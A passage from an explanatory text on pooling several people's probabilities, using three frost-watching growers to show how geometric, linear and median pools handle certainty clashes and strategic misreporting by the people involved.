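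It is worse when one principal is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false, because the geometric and multiplicative pools are then undefined. Tammet and colleagues point out that software that returns 1/2 in this case is using its own convention, not the pooling rule. For the growers, an error message would be more useful than a probability of 1/2, which nobody holds and no evidence supports.

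### When somebody gains by misreporting

Principals can have a reason to exaggerate even if they all want the same thing. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) describes two people who divide a shared fund between two possible outcomes. They have the same attitude to risk but disagree about the probabilities. The group invests according to the average of their reports, so each person wants the average to equal their own belief. If one person believes the first outcome has a probability of 0.6 and expects the other to report 0.1, they do best by reporting 1, which brings the average to 0.55. The other person, who does believe 0.1, then does best by reporting 0.

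Neither can now do better by changing their report, and the average report is 0.5, but it would have been 0.35 if both had been honest. Chambers and colleagues show that with two people the result is always the median of their true beliefs and 1/2. With three people, it is the median of their true beliefs, 1/3 and 2/3. If the growers divided a fund this way at noon, their beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in a hard frost would give a group probability of 1/3, whereas honest reports would average 0.267. The argument assumes that people know each other's beliefs, which is realistic for partners who have argued about frost for years.

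A liar has more power over a geometric pool than over a linear one. If Ben knows what Ana and Cleo will report at noon, he can cube his own credence in each state, divide it by both of theirs, and rescale. He would report (0.003, 0.067, 0.930), and the pool would become (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which is what he believes. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, proves that anybody with a weight strictly between zero and one can do this. In an equal-weight linear pool of three people, Ben controls only a third of the total, so even by reporting 1 he could raise the noon probability of a hard frost from 0.267 to at most 0.433.

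Feys concludes that no order-invariant rule for three or more states can treat people alike, preserve complete agreement, vary continuously and also leave nobody able to bring the result closer to their own opinion by lying. The proof assumes that every such rule is a geometric pool, which is true only of rules that treat each state separately. Without that condition, medians offer a way out. For each grower, the assistant could compute two figures:

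log(none / light) and log(hard / √(none × light)).

It would take the median of each figure across the three growers and convert the two medians back into credences. Shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's figures, so pooling before or after learning gives the same result. A lie about either figure can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the liar's true value. Lying therefore never helps, because Feys measures closeness by a distance whose square is a weighted sum of the squared gaps in these two figures. At noon both medians are Ana's, and after both reports the group would have a credence of 0.522 in a hard frost and hire the heaters.

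This rule ignores how strongly Ben and Cleo disagree with Ana, and a different choice of figures could change the answer. It may also fail to stop a grower who cares only about the probability of a hard frost from misreporting. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that, except in trivial cases, any rule that preserves consensus and isn't a dictatorship sometimes lets a member move the group's probability for some proposition towards their own by misreporting. Feys notes that with only two states, a median can be both fair and safe from this manipulation.

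The remaining defences are matters of judgement. The assistant can collect the noon credences privately and at the same time, so that Ben can't use the others' reports to calculate his lie, although he can still exaggerate in the direction he favours. It can ask for reasons when a report is extreme. Because nobody can check what Ben really believed at noon, it can also rely as much as possible on evidence that others can check, such as a public frost warning, which he can't easily alter.
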